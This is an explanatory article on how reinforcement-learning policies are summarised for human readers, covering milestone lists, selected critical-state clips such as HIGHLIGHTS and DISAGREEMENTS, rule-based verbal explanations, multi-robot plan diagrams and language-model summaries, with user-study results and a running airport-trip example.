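A trip of 115 minutes and one of 210 pass the same six milestones, so a traveller who has only 150 minutes can't tell from the list whether they will arrive in time. The assistant could also add the following times, in minutes after leaving home.

| Milestone | With an express | With a regular train |
|---|---|---|
| City station | 15 | 15 |
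| Downtown | 65 | 100 |
| Terminal | 80 | 115 |
| Checked in | 95 | 130 |
| Gate known | 110 or later | 145 or later |
| On the plane | 115 or later | 150 or later |

The traveller can now see that a regular train leaves no time to spare. The table is still much shorter than a list of traces, and the traveller can use it to check their progress along the way. Neither *TLdR* nor SSX adds probabilities or times to its milestones.

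### Asking for more detail

Sreedharan and colleagues expect readers to ask for more detail about what happens between two neighbouring milestones. The assistant would list the states in which the agent may first reach the earlier milestone, and the reader would pick one. The same method would then find the milestones between that state and the later milestone.

This should work well if the agent can reach a milestone in noticeably different conditions. Suppose some travellers reach the terminal with a bag and others without one. The reader could pick "at the terminal with a bag" and learn that the next milestone is the bag desk, which the full summary leaves out because not every traveller goes there.

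A reader who asks about the part of the trip with the two trains gets no new milestones, because the traveller can reach the city station in only one state and the routes from there to downtown have no other fact in common.

Here the reader needs an "either this or that" milestone, such as "on the express or on the regular train". The definition in *TLdR* covers these, and Sreedharan and colleagues prove that some set of such milestones accounts for every reachable state of any policy. The proof sorts the states by the smallest number of steps needed to reach them. Then, for each number, it uses "or" to join all the states that can be reached within that many steps. For the airport trip, one milestone for each step is enough: home, the city station, one of the two trains, downtown, and so on. But this list is just the original policy table without its actions. In triangle tireworld, the milestones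 would have to mention thousands of states. The researchers say they don't recommend summaries this complex, and their program doesn't produce any "or" milestones.

A useful summary would include only the alternatives and single facts that matter to its reader, which landmarks alone can't identify. If the description of the airport task included the fact "on a train", *TLdR* would report it as a landmark, so the summary depends partly on which facts the modeller included. Sreedharan and colleagues give the example of a planetary rover. Its engineers want milestones about fuel and engine performance, while a geologist wants to know when it will collect samples. They suggest combining landmarks with a method that first removes the facts a particular reader doesn't need.

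## Summarising a policy by showing selected states

A list of milestones doesn't show how the agent behaves between them. Other summaries show the agent acting at a few selected moments, usually in short video clips, and leave the viewer to infer the rest. Saulières lists 29 works on policy summaries, of which 13 show sequences of the agent's behaviour and 8 show single critical states.

People could also watch the agent at work. *HIGHLIGHTS* (Amir and Amir, 2018) argues that this takes too long and that much of what people would see is uninteresting, such as a self-driving car stuck in traffic for an hour. A short selection of moments saves time, but its value depends on which ones it includes.

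### States where the choice matters

HIGHLIGHTS, the method that Amir and Amir developed, looks for states in which a wrong action would be costly. The importance of a state s is

I(s) = max Q(s, a) − min Q(s, a),

which is the gap between the best and the worst action's Q-value. For a task with costs, it is the highest cost-to-go minus the lowest.

This score can't rank anything until the airport traveller has alternatives. Suppose a bus from the city station always takes 65 minutes to get downtown, and a slow coach from downtown accepts the same voucher as the shuttle but takes 90 minutes to reach the terminal.

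| State | Policy's action | Alternative | Importance |
|---|---|---|---|
| At the city station | Train: 126⅔ minutes to go | Bus: 65 + 65 = 130 minutes to go | 3⅓ |
| Downtown | Shuttle: 65 minutes to go | Coach: 90 + 50 = 140 minutes to go | 75 |

Of these two states, HIGHLIGHTS would show the one where the traveller boards the shuttle. This choice suits a viewer who wants to know whether the assistant avoids mistakes that cause long delays, since taking the bus delays the traveller by about three minutes and taking the coach by an hour and a quarter.

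Home scores higher still, because the taxi's cost-to-go is infinite. Someone could easily take the taxi by mistake, so home is worth showing in a clip. But the score always depends on the worst action, even if no agent would consider it, a limitation that Amir and Amir acknowledge. Suppose the traveller could give up at any point, and a missed flight counted as 500 minutes. The importance would then be 373⅓ at the city station, 435 downtown and 495 once the gate is known, so the score would mostly measure how close the traveller was to the plane.

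HIGHLIGHTS builds its summary while the agent runs in a simulator. In Amir and Amir's tests, it watched 50 games of Pac-Man and kept five clips of 40 states each:

1. At each step, it calculates the importance of the current state.
2. It adds the state if the summary still has room, or if the state is more important than the least important one in the summary, which it then drops.
3. It includes the states just before and after the chosen one, so that viewers can see the context.
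4. It ignores the next 50 states, so that the clips don't overlap.

The most important states are often similar, and five clips of nearly the same escape from a ghost are hardly more useful than one. A variant, HIGHLIGHTS-DIV, compares each new state with the most similar state already in the summary and replaces that state if the new one is more important. A less important state can therefore stay in the summary if it is different enough from the others.

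### Choosing between Pac-Man players

To test the summaries, Amir and Amir trained three Pac-Man agents for 200, 400 and 2,000 games, after which they scored 2,262, 2,732 and 3,826 points on average. Forty online workers watched summaries of two agents at a time, without seeing the scores, and chose one to play on their behalf, earning a bonus if they chose the better agent. Some summaries came from HIGHLIGHTS, some used randomly chosen clips, and others showed the first clips of a game, as if the viewer had watched until time ran out.

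The odds of a correct choice were about 12 times as high with HIGHLIGHTS as with the first clips, and 2.4 times as high as with random clips. The advantage over random clips was significant only for the agents trained for 400 and 2,000 games. The difference between the weakest and the strongest agent was easy to see even in random clips, and the two weaker agents were hard to tell apart with any summary.

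The first clips were most misleading when the agents differed most. The best agent seems to have taken more risks early in the game, and some participants expected a ghost to catch it soon. A sample of an agent's real behaviour can therefore mislead people if it comes from only one part of the task.

In a second experiment with 48 people, HIGHLIGHTS-DIV helped with the hardest comparison, between the two weaker agents. The odds of a correct choice were 4.2 times as high as with the original method. Participants often mentioned a clip in which a ghost caught the weaker of the two. HIGHLIGHTS-DIV made no significant difference to the two easier comparisons.

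People's confidence didn't always match their accuracy. Where participants in the first experiment were more accurate with HIGHLIGHTS than with random clips, they were no more confident. Amir and Amir suggest that viewers of a short summary may think it is sufficient because they don't know what it leaves out. If so, asking people whether they feel ready to approve a policy is a poor way to check whether they understand it.

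These experiments involved chance, because the ghosts chase Pac-Man 80% of the time and otherwise move randomly. However, participants only had to say which agent was better, not how often a ghost would catch each one.

### Critical states and when to take control

A supervisor who can intervene needs to know when the agent will cope by itself. Huang, Bhatia and colleagues (2018), in *Establishing Appropriate Trust via Critical States*, propose showing the states in which the agent strongly prefers a few actions to the rest. They define these critical states in two ways. In the first, a state is critical if the best action's Q-value exceeds the average over all actions by more than a chosen threshold. In the second, a state is critical if the agent's choices there have low entropy, a measure of how evenly they are spread over the available actions.

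Entropy helps identify critical states only if the agent acts randomly when its choice matters little. Huang and colleagues therefore used a training method that rewards the agent for acting randomly as well as for succeeding. The airport policy always takes the same action in a given state, so its entropy is always zero and every state would count as critical. The researchers found Q-values more reliable in practice, because an agent may learn to raise its entropy by exploiting quirks of its environment.

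Ranking states by the gap to the average action instead of the worst can change which states come first. Suppose a second shuttle company also accepts the voucher but takes 16 minutes, so the costs-to-go downtown are 65, 66 and 140 minutes. The gap to the worst action is still 75 minutes, but the gap to the average is only 25⅓. Some later work uses the gap to the second-best action, which is 1 minute here. That gap is useful for judging whether the exact choice matters, but it doesn't show how much worse the coach is.

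Huang and colleagues first tested how 72 people react to different errors in a set of critical states from the video game Pong. One group saw only the statistic that the policy wins 95% of its games. The others saw sets of critical states that the researchers had put together by hand. Trust fell sharply when the agent took a wrong action in one of these states. It did not fall significantly when the set left out a critical state or included an unimportant one. Viewers seem to notice a wrong action much more readily than a gap in what the agent has learned. Almost half of those who had seen only correct behaviour would still have taken control in a similar state.

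The main study used two policies for steering a car past slower traffic. The first, trained for 10,000 rounds, crashed about once in 700 steps. The second, trained for 3,000 rounds, crashed only slightly more often, about once in 640 steps, but failed in some simple situations that the first handled. The researchers ran each policy for 10,000 steps, sorted the most critical tenth of the states into ten groups by similarity, and showed the most critical state from each group.

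Sixty people saw either these critical states, randomly chosen states or a one-minute video, then said how likely they would be to take control in nine situations. Those who had seen critical states were significantly more likely to take control from the worse policy than from the better one (p = 0.001). The other groups made no such distinction. Trust ratings followed the same pattern, but the differences were not significant.

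Showing people critical states also made them less likely to take control from either policy, including the worse one. It is hard to say how much they should have relied on the policies, because many of the crashes in this simulator were unavoidable.

### Ranking whole runs

The gap between Q-values can be large throughout a bad run. *Know your Trajectory* (Clifford, Jay and colleagues, 2025) averaged the HIGHLIGHTS score over each run and ranked runs from all stages of an agent's training. In a task where the agent must land a spacecraft on the moon, the five highest-ranked runs all reached the limit of 1,000 steps, and their average reward was 116.87. Multiplying the score by a measure of how close the agent was to its goal gave a new top five, which averaged 319 steps and a reward of 207.13. In a second task, the top runs were only slightly shorter after this change, at 68.8 steps instead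 of 70.

But Clifford and colleagues were looking for the agent's best runs, which are a poor basis for deciding whether to approve a policy because they leave out its failures. They also didn't test their selections on viewers. Their result is still a reason not to rank whole runs by the original score, which Amir and Amir did not design for that purpose.

### Choosing states from which viewers can infer the rest

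A viewer may learn nothing new from a high-stakes state. Anyone who knows about the slow coach would probably guess that the traveller takes the shuttle. An alternative is to choose examples by predicting what viewers will infer from them. In *Enabling Robots to Communicate their Objectives*, Huang, Held and colleagues (2017) had a robot model how people infer its objective and choose the behaviour from which they would learn most. They found that the examples worked better with certain models that allowed for people making inexact inferences.

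Lage, Lifschitz and colleagues (2019), in *Exploring Computational User Models for Agent Policy Summarization*, state the problem as choosing a set T of k examples, each consisting of a state and the agent's action there, that maximises

ρ(π̂(T, M), π*).

Here π* is the agent's policy, M is a model of how the viewer generalises, π̂(T, M) is the policy that viewer would infer from the examples T, and ρ measures how similar the two policies are. The best examples therefore depend on how the viewer generalises.

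Lage and colleagues compared two models. In the imitation model, viewers expect the agent to act as it did in similar states. Someone who has seen the traveller ride an express downtown will expect the same on a regular train. The selection method for this model adds examples one at a time, choosing whichever leaves the fewest wrong predictions about the remaining states.

In the goal-inference model, viewers work out what the agent wants and use that to predict what it would do. Taking the shuttle instead of the coach, for example, suggests that the traveller wants to save time. Each choice rules out the goals under which another action would have been better. The selection method looks for a small set of runs that rules out as many wrong goals as the whole policy would.

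The researchers first used computer models in place of human viewers in three tasks: a nine-by-nine grid of coloured squares with different rewards, a small version of Pac-Man, and a simulation of HIV treatment in which the agent switches two drugs on or off. With few exceptions, the simulated viewers did best with examples chosen for their own way of reasoning. For one pair of grid summaries, simulated viewers correctly predicted 78% and 100% of nine test actions from the summary that matched their reasoning, but 11% and 22% from the other.

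They then asked 147 people to predict the agent's action in nine new states, with the examples still in view.

| Task | Examples chosen for imitation | Examples chosen for goal inference | Random guessing |
|---|---|---|---|
| HIV treatment | 45% correct | 33% correct | 25% correct |
| Coloured grid | 38% correct | 37% correct | 20% correct |

In the HIV task, 78% of people described something like imitation, such as matching the blood tests to the nearest example, and only one person described inferring a goal. The examples chosen for imitation helped significantly, as the simulations had predicted.

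In the grid task, 27% of people described inferring a goal and 15% described imitation, while the other answers were too vague to classify. The choice of examples made no difference in this task, even among those who inferred a goal. But the 20 people who inferred a goal got 66% of the actions right, compared with 27% for the 11 who imitated. Both groups were small, and those who inferred a goal may have understood the task better. Still, how people reasoned seems to have mattered more in this task than which examples they saw.

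Even the best average in the table, 45% per action, is too low to predict a whole run reliably. At that rate, a person has about a 9% chance of correctly predicting three independent actions in a row.

### Viewers who misunderstand the task

Both models assume that the viewer knows how the task works. Lage and colleagues told participants that the agent in the grid moved only according to colour, but some still concluded that it was heading for the centre of the screen. Even good examples can support a wrong theory like this, especially if the high-value squares lie near the centre.

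A viewer who doesn't know about the voucher could make the same kind of mistake. The traveller walks to the station instead of taking a 15-minute taxi, so the viewer might reasonably conclude that the traveller wants to save money. If the coach is cheaper than the shuttle, this viewer will predict that the traveller takes the coach. A clip of the traveller boarding the shuttle would show that the theory is wrong, but not why the traveller avoided the taxi. A viewer who imitates is less likely to make this mistake, but can predict little about states unlike those in the clips.

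*TLdR* avoids selected states partly for this reason. Lage and colleagues recommend involving the viewer in choosing examples, so that the summary suits how that person reasons. *Integrating Policy Summaries with Reward Decomposition for Explaining Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2022) combines summaries with a breakdown of the reward the agent expects from each source. The breakdown could show the viewer that the traveller values time, although the voucher would still need a sentence of explanation. Researchers had earlier combined summaries with saliency maps, which mark the parts of an image that influenced the agent's action. According to the paper, that combination was lacking.

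### Clips that show how two agents differ

Sometimes people have to choose between two agents that are both fairly good. Separate summaries may show both agents doing the same sensible thing in the same important states. Amitai and Amir (2022), in *I Don't Think So*, therefore developed DISAGREEMENTS, a method that looks for states in which two agents choose different actions:

1. One agent leads, and at each state the program checks what the other agent would have done.
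2. When they disagree, the program lets the other agent follow its own choice for a few steps and records both paths. It then returns the other agent to the point of disagreement, from which it follows the leader again.
3. The program repeats the simulations with the roles reversed, because the leader determines which states the agents reach.
4. It ranks the disagreements by how much the last states on the two paths differ in value, using the sum of both agents' valuations on a common scale.

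Ranking by the last state filters out disagreements that don't matter. For instance, two cars may overtake a lorry on different sides and be in the same position a few seconds later.

Amitai and Amir tested the method with Frogger, a game in which a frog must cross a road and a river. The best of their three agents scored about 110,000 points on average, roughly twice as many as either of the others. Seventy-four people saw either two separate HIGHLIGHTS summaries or a DISAGREEMENTS summary with both agents on the same screen, then chose which agent they thought was better. Those who saw the DISAGREEMENTS summary were right significantly more often in all three comparisons.

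People who saw the separate summaries often thought the best agent was indecisive. Amitai and Amir trace this to a single clip in which the frog jumps back and forth between logs. Each agent's summary had only five clips, so this one made up a fifth of what viewers saw.

A second study, with 45 people, used cars on a motorway. The researchers had rewarded the cars for different things, such as keeping their distance or driving fast in the right-hand lane, and participants said which car showed a given trait more strongly. DISAGREEMENTS did significantly better in one of the two comparisons, but mostly because the HIGHLIGHTS clips happened to show the car that kept its distance only in the right-hand lane. In the other comparison, the disagreement clips showed a careful car speeding along an empty lane, which made it look less careful than it was. Neither study found a significant difference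 in people's confidence or satisfaction.

### Judging whether an update helped

When an agent learns from its user's corrections, the user also has an old and a new policy to compare. Solomon, Amir and Ben-Porat (2025), in *Assessing Policy Updates*, studied this with 280 people. The agent moved around a board, collecting coloured balls worth different amounts and avoiding lava. In each of five rounds, participants watched the agent and corrected its actions. The system then picked the stored policy that best agreed with all the corrections so far.

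Three groups saw the old and new policies side by side and could reject the update. One group saw them on the board they had just corrected, another on a random board, and the third on the board where the two policies' scores differed most. A control group saw no demonstration and got every update automatically. In that group, 74% of the updates improved the agent on the corrected board, but only 65% improved its average over 18 boards.

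Judged by that average, participants made the best choices when they saw the board with the largest difference. Their advantage was greatest when the update had not helped. They then chose the better policy 72.7% of the time, compared with 42.0% for people who saw the corrected board again. People who saw the corrected board again were better at judging that board. When the update helped there, 89.8% of their choices were right, compared with 77.7% for people who saw the board with the largest difference.

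The group that saw the largest differences also ended up with better agents than the control group and the group that saw random boards. At the end, participants chose whether to let the agent play for a bonus or play for it themselves. The largest-difference group was the only one in which those who chose the agent had significantly better agents than those who chose to play. But people who saw the corrected board were just as satisfied with their demonstrations, and they felt more strongly that the demonstrations showed the effect of their corrections. As with the Pac-Man summaries, people's impressions of an explanation were a poor measure of how much it helped them.

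The right board would be harder to find in a real system. Solomon and colleagues chose it with the same scoring rule that determined which policy was better. A system that relies on corrections often has no such rule, because nobody has written down exactly what the user wants. The researchers also note that they used a simple grid and non-expert participants.

### When chance decides the outcome

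The HIGHLIGHTS score measures how much the agent's choice matters, not how much luck matters. The table below compares the two for the airport trip, with the bus and the coach as the only added alternatives. The last column gives the difference in average remaining minutes between the best and worst results of the policy's action.

| State | Gap between best and worst action | Gap between best and worst result |
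|---|---|---|
| At the city station | 3⅓ | 35 |
| Downtown | 75 | 0 |
| Checked in, no gate yet | 0 | 30 |

The two columns rank the states differently. The shuttle is the most important choice and involves no chance. For a traveller with a deadline, which train comes matters far more than the choice between train and bus, but HIGHLIGHTS would rank the city station well below downtown. It would also ignore the wait for the gate, because the traveller has only one possible action there.

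Other criteria can find some of these states. *Redefining Counterfactual Explanations for Reinforcement Learning* (2022) describes summaries that select states by how often the agent visits them, how confident it is, or whether they are better or worse than the states around them. The regular train would count as worse than the states around it, because the average remaining time is 150 minutes there, compared with 126⅔ at the city station before it and 65 downtown after it. A clip of that ride would show the traveller the slow train, but not that it comes one day in three.

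Huang and colleagues' definitions of a critical state can also miss choices that a policy makes at random. When the assistant tosses a coin between the quick, risky route and the slow, safe one, its penalty for missed flights gives the two routes equal value. The value gap is then zero and the entropy is at its maximum, so neither definition would count the state as critical. Yet the person approving the policy would probably want to see this choice more than any other.

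Even when a summary includes the right state, a clip of that state shows only one outcome. A clip of the first wait at the airport ends with an announcement half the time, and the viewer can't tell from one clip whether its ending is typical. Selecting clips for diversity makes this worse, because it treats two clips that start from the same state as duplicates even if they end differently.

Side-by-side clips of two agents can also mislead. Suppose another assistant lets every regular train go and waits for an express, with trains half an hour apart. From the city station, this policy takes 130 minutes on average, slightly longer than the original policy. The two assistants disagree only when a regular train comes. The original policy then gets the traveller downtown in 85 minutes. Under the other policy, the next train is an express two times out of three, and the trip then takes 30 + 50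 = 80 minutes. Most of the clips would therefore show the traveller arriving sooner under the worse policy.

Picking the clips with the biggest time difference would reverse that impression but exaggerate the rival's disadvantage. The rival saves at most 5 minutes, but it loses at least 25 when the next train is also regular. The selected clips would show only those days, although the rival's average loss at that point is 10 minutes. DISAGREEMENTS compares the values of states instead of travel times, but it also records one run for each disagreement and gives priority to large differences.

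Showing several runs from the same state, with the frequency of each outcome, would address this. Lang and colleagues do this for patrol routes by showing simulated guards as dots that scatter across a map. Amir and Amir recommend that summaries include how likely a state is, so that viewers don't give too much or too little weight to a single event. Their tests didn't include this information, and none of the studies of clips described here asked people to estimate how often something would happen.

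### Failures that the clips never show

A selection method can pick only from the states it has recorded. If a failure occurs in one run out of 1,000, 50 simulated runs have about a 5% chance (1 − 0.999⁵⁰) of including it. The ten runs that Amitai and Amir used for DISAGREEMENTS would have a 1% chance. A 95% chance of recording the failure at least once would require about 3,000 runs, which may be feasible in a fast simulator but not with a physical robot.

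The program must then recognise the failure as important, and most of these methods judge importance from the agent's own Q-values. If an agent fails because it misjudges a situation, its Q-values may not show that the situation is dangerous. If the assistant's Q-values didn't reflect that the taxi uses up the voucher, it would take the taxi without rating the decision as critical. Amir and Amir suggest combining the judgements of several agents. Huang and colleagues rely on viewers to notice that a critical state is missing. They admit that this is demanding, and the participants in their Pong study weren't good at it.

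More simulation won't show how an agent behaves in states it never reaches in its usual environment. In Frost and colleagues' example, an agent always starts in the same room and heads for the goal, so no recording shows what it would do in another room. They use a second, exploratory policy to steer the agent somewhere new, then return control to its original policy and record what happens. Unlike placing the agent in a random state, this ensures that the clips only show states it can reach.

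The same method could show what the airport assistant does when the traveller has taken a taxi by mistake and is downtown without a voucher, a state that the policy table leaves out.

Frost and colleagues ran a user study comparing clips of this kind with random clips and clips of critical states. The new clips helped people more than the alternatives in only one of the two prediction tasks. The researchers programmed the exploratory policy by hand for a small grid, and they don't expect the method to help if the rules of the new environment are very different.

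### Asking the agent for more clips

Viewers who suspect that something is missing could ask to see it. According to Rachum, Amitai and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating RL Explainability Methods by How Much They Help Fix Bugs*, a system called ASQ-IT lets people query an agent's behaviour repeatedly, and a user study found that this made them better at identifying faults. The airport traveller could use such a system to ask for trips with a regular train, but would need to suspect a problem already to know what to ask for.

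Rachum and colleagues plan to compare explanation methods by whether they help someone repair a broken agent. In one proposed test, a temperature sensor in a data centre reads 5°C too high, and the cooling agent acts on the false reading. A language model that writes code then tries to repair the agent. It can use an explanation method repeatedly within a set budget. The score is how well the repaired agent performs. The model also attempts the repair without any explanation method. This control matters because in ALMANACS, an earlier benchmark, no explanation method did better than having no explanation.

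The research plan, published in August 2026, contains no results yet. Rachum and colleagues warn that what helps a language model may not help a person. Repairing an agent is also an engineer's task, so even a good score would be weak evidence that a traveller can judge a policy before a trip.

*Objective Metrics for Human-Subjects Evaluation in Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (2025) proposes asking non-engineers to predict the agent's next action or its goal, instead of asking how well they think they understand the agent. *A Comparative User Evaluation of XRL Explanations using Goal Identification* (2025) used the goal question to compare four other kinds of explanation in Pac-Man. These questions are better than ratings, but a traveller could answer both correctly without knowing that the trip takes more than 150 minutes one day in four.

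Clips work better for agents whose actions are easy to see, such as a car or a Pac-Man player, than for a phone assistant, where a video would show little more than a screen. Amir and Amir expect that agents like the phone assistant will need a different way of presenting their states, such as a list of the relevant features.

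## Describing a policy in words

A phone assistant can instead describe its policy in a few sentences. To do this, it needs words for its states and has to leave out most of the policy. If chance affects the trip, it also has to express the odds in a way the traveller will interpret correctly.

### From states to a rule

Hayes and Shah (2017), in *Improving Robot Controller Transparency Through Autonomous Policy Explanation*, developed a system with which robots can describe their policies and answer co-workers' questions. For the airport trip, it would answer "When do you wait?" roughly as follows:

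1. A programmer supplies yes-or-no statements in terms the reader knows, such as "downtown", "checked in" and "gate known".
2. The program works out which statements are true in each state, and separates the states in which the policy waits from all the others.
3. It looks for the shortest combination of statements that is true in every waiting state and in no other state.
4. It puts this combination into a sentence template.

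The answer is "when you have checked in and don't know the gate". It needs both parts because a traveller who knows the gate has also checked in, but boards instead of waiting. In step 3, the program shortens the rule by merging descriptions that differ in only one statement. For example, the traveller rides downtown when on a train that is an express and also when on a train that isn't, so the rule becomes "when on a train". Hayes and Shah applied the system to robots that used hand-written rules, learned tables or neural networks.

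The shortest rule can leave out a fact that matters only when something goes wrong. Under the airport policy, a traveller who is downtown always has the voucher. If the program can ignore combinations that never occur, it will answer "When do you take the shuttle?" with "when downtown". A traveller who took a taxi by mistake and has no voucher would follow this rule and be unable to pay for the shuttle.

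*Toward Policy Explanations for Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Boggess, Kraus and Feng, 2022) reports another problem with applying the method to teams of robots. In the paper's example, a drone can rescue a victim only with the help of a ground robot. The original method's answer to "When does the drone rescue the victim?" included whether a ground robot had detected a fire or an obstacle, which is irrelevant, but omitted the need for a ground robot's help. The rule behind this answer separated the recorded states correctly, but partly by coincidence.

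Boggess and colleagues therefore added a filter that uses knowledge of the task to pick out the robots, facts and joint actions relevant to each question. The filter also saves time, because the search for the shortest rule grows exponentially with the number of statements. For one team of four robots, the original method had not finished after an hour, while the filtered version took 31 milliseconds.

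In a study with 116 people, participants averaged 5.2 correct answers out of 6 with the filtered explanations and 2.3 with the original ones. Two of the three published sample questions have yes-or-no answers, and the other offers five actions. If all six questions had the same mix, guessing would give an average of 4 × 1/2 + 2 × 1/5 = 2.4 correct answers. The original explanations therefore seem not to have helped, even though they were short and matched the records.

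Neither version handles randomised policies well. Boggess and colleagues' method counts the robots as taking an action in a state if they ever take it there, however rarely. If the airport assistant chooses between the two routes by coin toss, "When do you take route A?" and "When do you take route B?" both get the answer "when at home".

### Telling the most likely story

Questions like these help only people who already know what to ask. To give an overview, Boggess and colleagues describe the most likely sequence of events. They simulate the team and count how often each simplified state leads to each other one. They then find the most probable path from the start to the goal, using the same logarithms as SSX, and keep only the moments when robots complete a task.

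In one example with three robots, the simplified policy still has 63 states and 577 transitions. The most probable path passes through eight states, and the summary has three entries: the drone and a ground robot rescue the victim, two ground robots remove an obstacle, and the drone puts out a fire.

The 116 participants also saw the most probable path as a chart of tasks and as an animation. They averaged 1.8 correct answers out of 2 with the chart and 0.9 with the animation. They rated the chart as more complete, but their other ratings did not differ significantly. The chart made facts about the path easier to find. But both forms left out every other path, so the study couldn't test whether participants realised that the team might do something else.

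The most probable path may not be very probable. For the airport trip, its probability is one in three. The path for a team of five robots in Boggess and colleagues' tests has 24 states. If each of the 23 moves had a probability of 90%, the team would follow the whole path 9% of the time.

The list of tasks is often more reliable than the path, because many paths can produce the same list. For example, every airport trip passes the same milestones. But the most probable path can produce an unusual list. Suppose a team has a 30% chance of taking a path on which it rescues the victim before fighting the fire. It has a 10% chance of taking each of seven other paths, on which it fights the fire first and takes various detours. A summary based on the most probable path will put the rescue first, which is wrong 70% of the time.

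### Teams without a shared clock

In later work, Boggess and colleagues count whole plans instead. They designed this method for agents that act separately, each following its own policy and seeing only its own surroundings. No single record shows the order of the whole team's actions.

Two colleagues on their way to the same flight can illustrate the method. One collects the visas, checks in and finds the gate. The other changes some money and checks in, and they do the check-in together. The program builds a diagram from their separate records:

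1. It makes one box for each task and labels it with everyone who took part, so the joint check-in gets a single box with both travellers on it.
2. It draws an arrow from each task to the next one in the same traveller's record.
3. It removes any arrow that the other arrows already imply.

The diagram shows that the visas and the money both come before check-in, and finding the gate comes after it. No arrow connects the visas and the money because the records don't show which came first. So a missing arrow can mean that the order is unknown, even if the order is always the same.

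Each simulated run gives one diagram. For their user study, Boggess and colleagues simulated 100 runs and turned the three most frequent diagrams into words. Participants saw a table of who does what, a list of rules about the order of tasks, and the share of runs in which each plan occurred. A red border marked the most frequent plan.

The alternative was a separate graph for each robot that highlighted its most likely sequence. Separate graphs can show a combination of tasks that never occurs. Suppose robot 1 fights the fire 60% of the time, while robot 2 either rescues the victim (30%) or clears an obstacle (30%). The other 40% of the time, robot 1 rescues the victim and robot 2 fights the fire. Fighting the fire is each robot's most likely task, so the highlighted sequences show both robots doing it, although they never do it together.

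Twenty people used both kinds of summary. On average, they answered 4.25 out of 6 questions correctly with the diagrams in words and 3.1 with the separate graphs, in about the same time. The questions were about which robots could do a task, which were most likely to do it, and whether one task had to come before another. None were about how often a plan would occur, so the study provides little evidence about whether people understood the percentages.

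Showing the most frequent plan also works less well for large teams. In a test with nine robots and seven tasks, all 100 runs produced different diagrams, so there was no most frequent plan. A reader would learn more from the rules shared by all 100 diagrams, which would resemble a list of landmarks.

### "Must" and "may"

The same paper uses these diagrams to answer questions. For "When do robots 2 and 4 do task C?", the program looks for tasks that come before C in the runs where those robots complete it. The answer uses "must" if the diagrams determine the order and "may" if they don't, as in "task B may need to be completed". For "Why don't they do task C now?", the program lists the missing conditions. This identifies an obstacle but doesn't justify the team's choice over an alternative.

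In a separate study, 21 people used these answers to predict what robots would do in a search-and-rescue task. They made significantly more correct predictions with these answers than with a version that listed only definite conditions. For "When", "Why not" and "What" questions, the average gain was between 2.2 and 3.0 times the standard deviation of individual gains, a very large effect. Participants also rated the answers higher on all seven scales, including trust, and took no longer to reply.

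The comparison was somewhat uneven, because the other version left out possible conditions and had no good way of describing tasks that robots share. Still, people evidently could make use of "may" when a description included it. One sample question offered "maybe" as an answer. But the study doesn't show what probability readers attach to "may", and the method uses the word for anything from a rare exception to a near certainty, as well as for cases where the records don't show the order.

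Too many uncertain conditions make an answer useless. For a warehouse team with four robots and 19 tasks, the answers to "When" questions contained 153 possible conditions and no definite ones.

The answers to "What do the robots do after this task?" have the opposite fault. The program lists a task as certain if it directly follows in at least one simulated run. For the airport trip, it would report that the traveller takes both the express and the regular train after reaching the city station. A program could easily avoid this by counting the runs that contain each task.

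### Summaries written by a language model

Templates can express only what a programmer has prepared for. A language model can look for patterns that nobody has listed in advance, but it may also invent some. Admoni, Hallak and colleagues (2026), in *From Actions to Words*, present the final version of SySLLM, the method that called an agent's random actions "unstructured". It works in five steps:

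1. The agent performs its task several times: 50 times in small grid worlds, and five times in Crafter, a longer survival game.
2. Hand-written rules turn every observation and action into words, such as a description of a locked door ahead and the action "move forward".
3. A language model, GPT-4 Turbo, receives these records with a description of the task. The instructions ask for recurring behaviour, differences between runs and figures on performance.
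4. If the records are too long, the model summarises them in parts and then summarises the summaries.
5. The model writes several candidate summaries. A second model represents each as a point, so that similar texts are close together, and the program picks a candidate at a middling distance from the centre. The nearest ones tend to be too general and the furthest too specific.

The last step compares the candidates with one another, not with the records, so it will probably keep a mistake that most of them share and drop a rare event that only one mentions. Step 4 can also lose information about probabilities. If each part of the records yields the phrase "occasionally fails", the model can't calculate the agent's overall failure rate from these phrases.

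To check for invented claims, Admoni and colleagues showed a two-minute video of each agent to graduate students with experience in reinforcement learning. The students wrote their own summaries from almost the same instructions as the model. The researchers broke all the summaries into single claims and gave one point for a match and half a point for a partial match. On average, the model's summaries covered 84% of the students' claims. The students then judged the model's remaining claims, and the average score for correctness was also 84%. All the students who judged the claims about one agent rejected the claim that it often checked for walls in its path and beside it.

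The researchers conclude that the model invented very little. But a two-minute video is a weak test of claims about 50 episodes, especially claims about how often something happens. With the first version of the paper, Admoni and colleagues published a full example for an agent that has to find a key and unlock a door. The example refers to 70 episodes, although the researchers had recorded 50. The model may have taken the number from its instructions, which gave 70 as the maximum number of steps.

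The example also omits the agent's failure rate, although the instructions were to include success rates. The agent failed in 7% of 500 test runs. At that rate, the chance of 50 runs without a failure is 0.93⁵⁰, or about 3%, so the model's records almost certainly included at least one failure. The summary presents variation in the agent's route as a possible way to discover better paths, even though the agent had finished training. The experts gave the summary an average correctness score of 86%, slightly above the overall average.

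An ordinary program could prevent some of these errors by counting the runs, failures and delays, so that the model only has to put the totals into words.

In the user study, 192 participants watched two minutes of an agent's behaviour and then compared the model's text with clips chosen by HIGHLIGHTS-DIV, and 75.5% preferred the text. But when they had to match a summary to the right agent, the text gave no significant advantage for any of the three agents. For one agent, readers of the text were more confident but not significantly more accurate.

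Some participants liked the text because it gave reasons. One had noticed the agent turning at odd moments and wrote, "The summary explains why." But the model was given only observations, actions and rewards, so any reason in the text was a guess. A fluent guess may convince people more than an assertion with no reason attached. In *Planning with Verbal Communication for Human-Robot Collaboration* (Nikolaidis, Kwon and colleagues, 2017), people carried a virtual table with a robot that sometimes claimed to know the best way to do the task. Many didn't believe it. When the robot simply told them which way to turn the table, all of them adopted its better strategy.

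### Percentages, frequencies and "likely"

Even an accurate summary can mislead readers who misunderstand its odds. Words such as "likely" are easy to read but vague. The assistant could use "likely" both for an express that comes two days in three and for a gate announcement that comes within an hour 15 times in 16.

People can misread probability words even when the words have official definitions. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change publishes a scale on which "very likely" means a probability above 90%. In *Improving Communication of Uncertainty in the Reports of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change*, Budescu, Broomell and Por (2009) tested how the public reads such terms. People's estimates were closer to 50% than the panel intended and varied from person to person. Putting a numerical range next to each word made the estimates more consistent and brought them closer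 to the official meaning.

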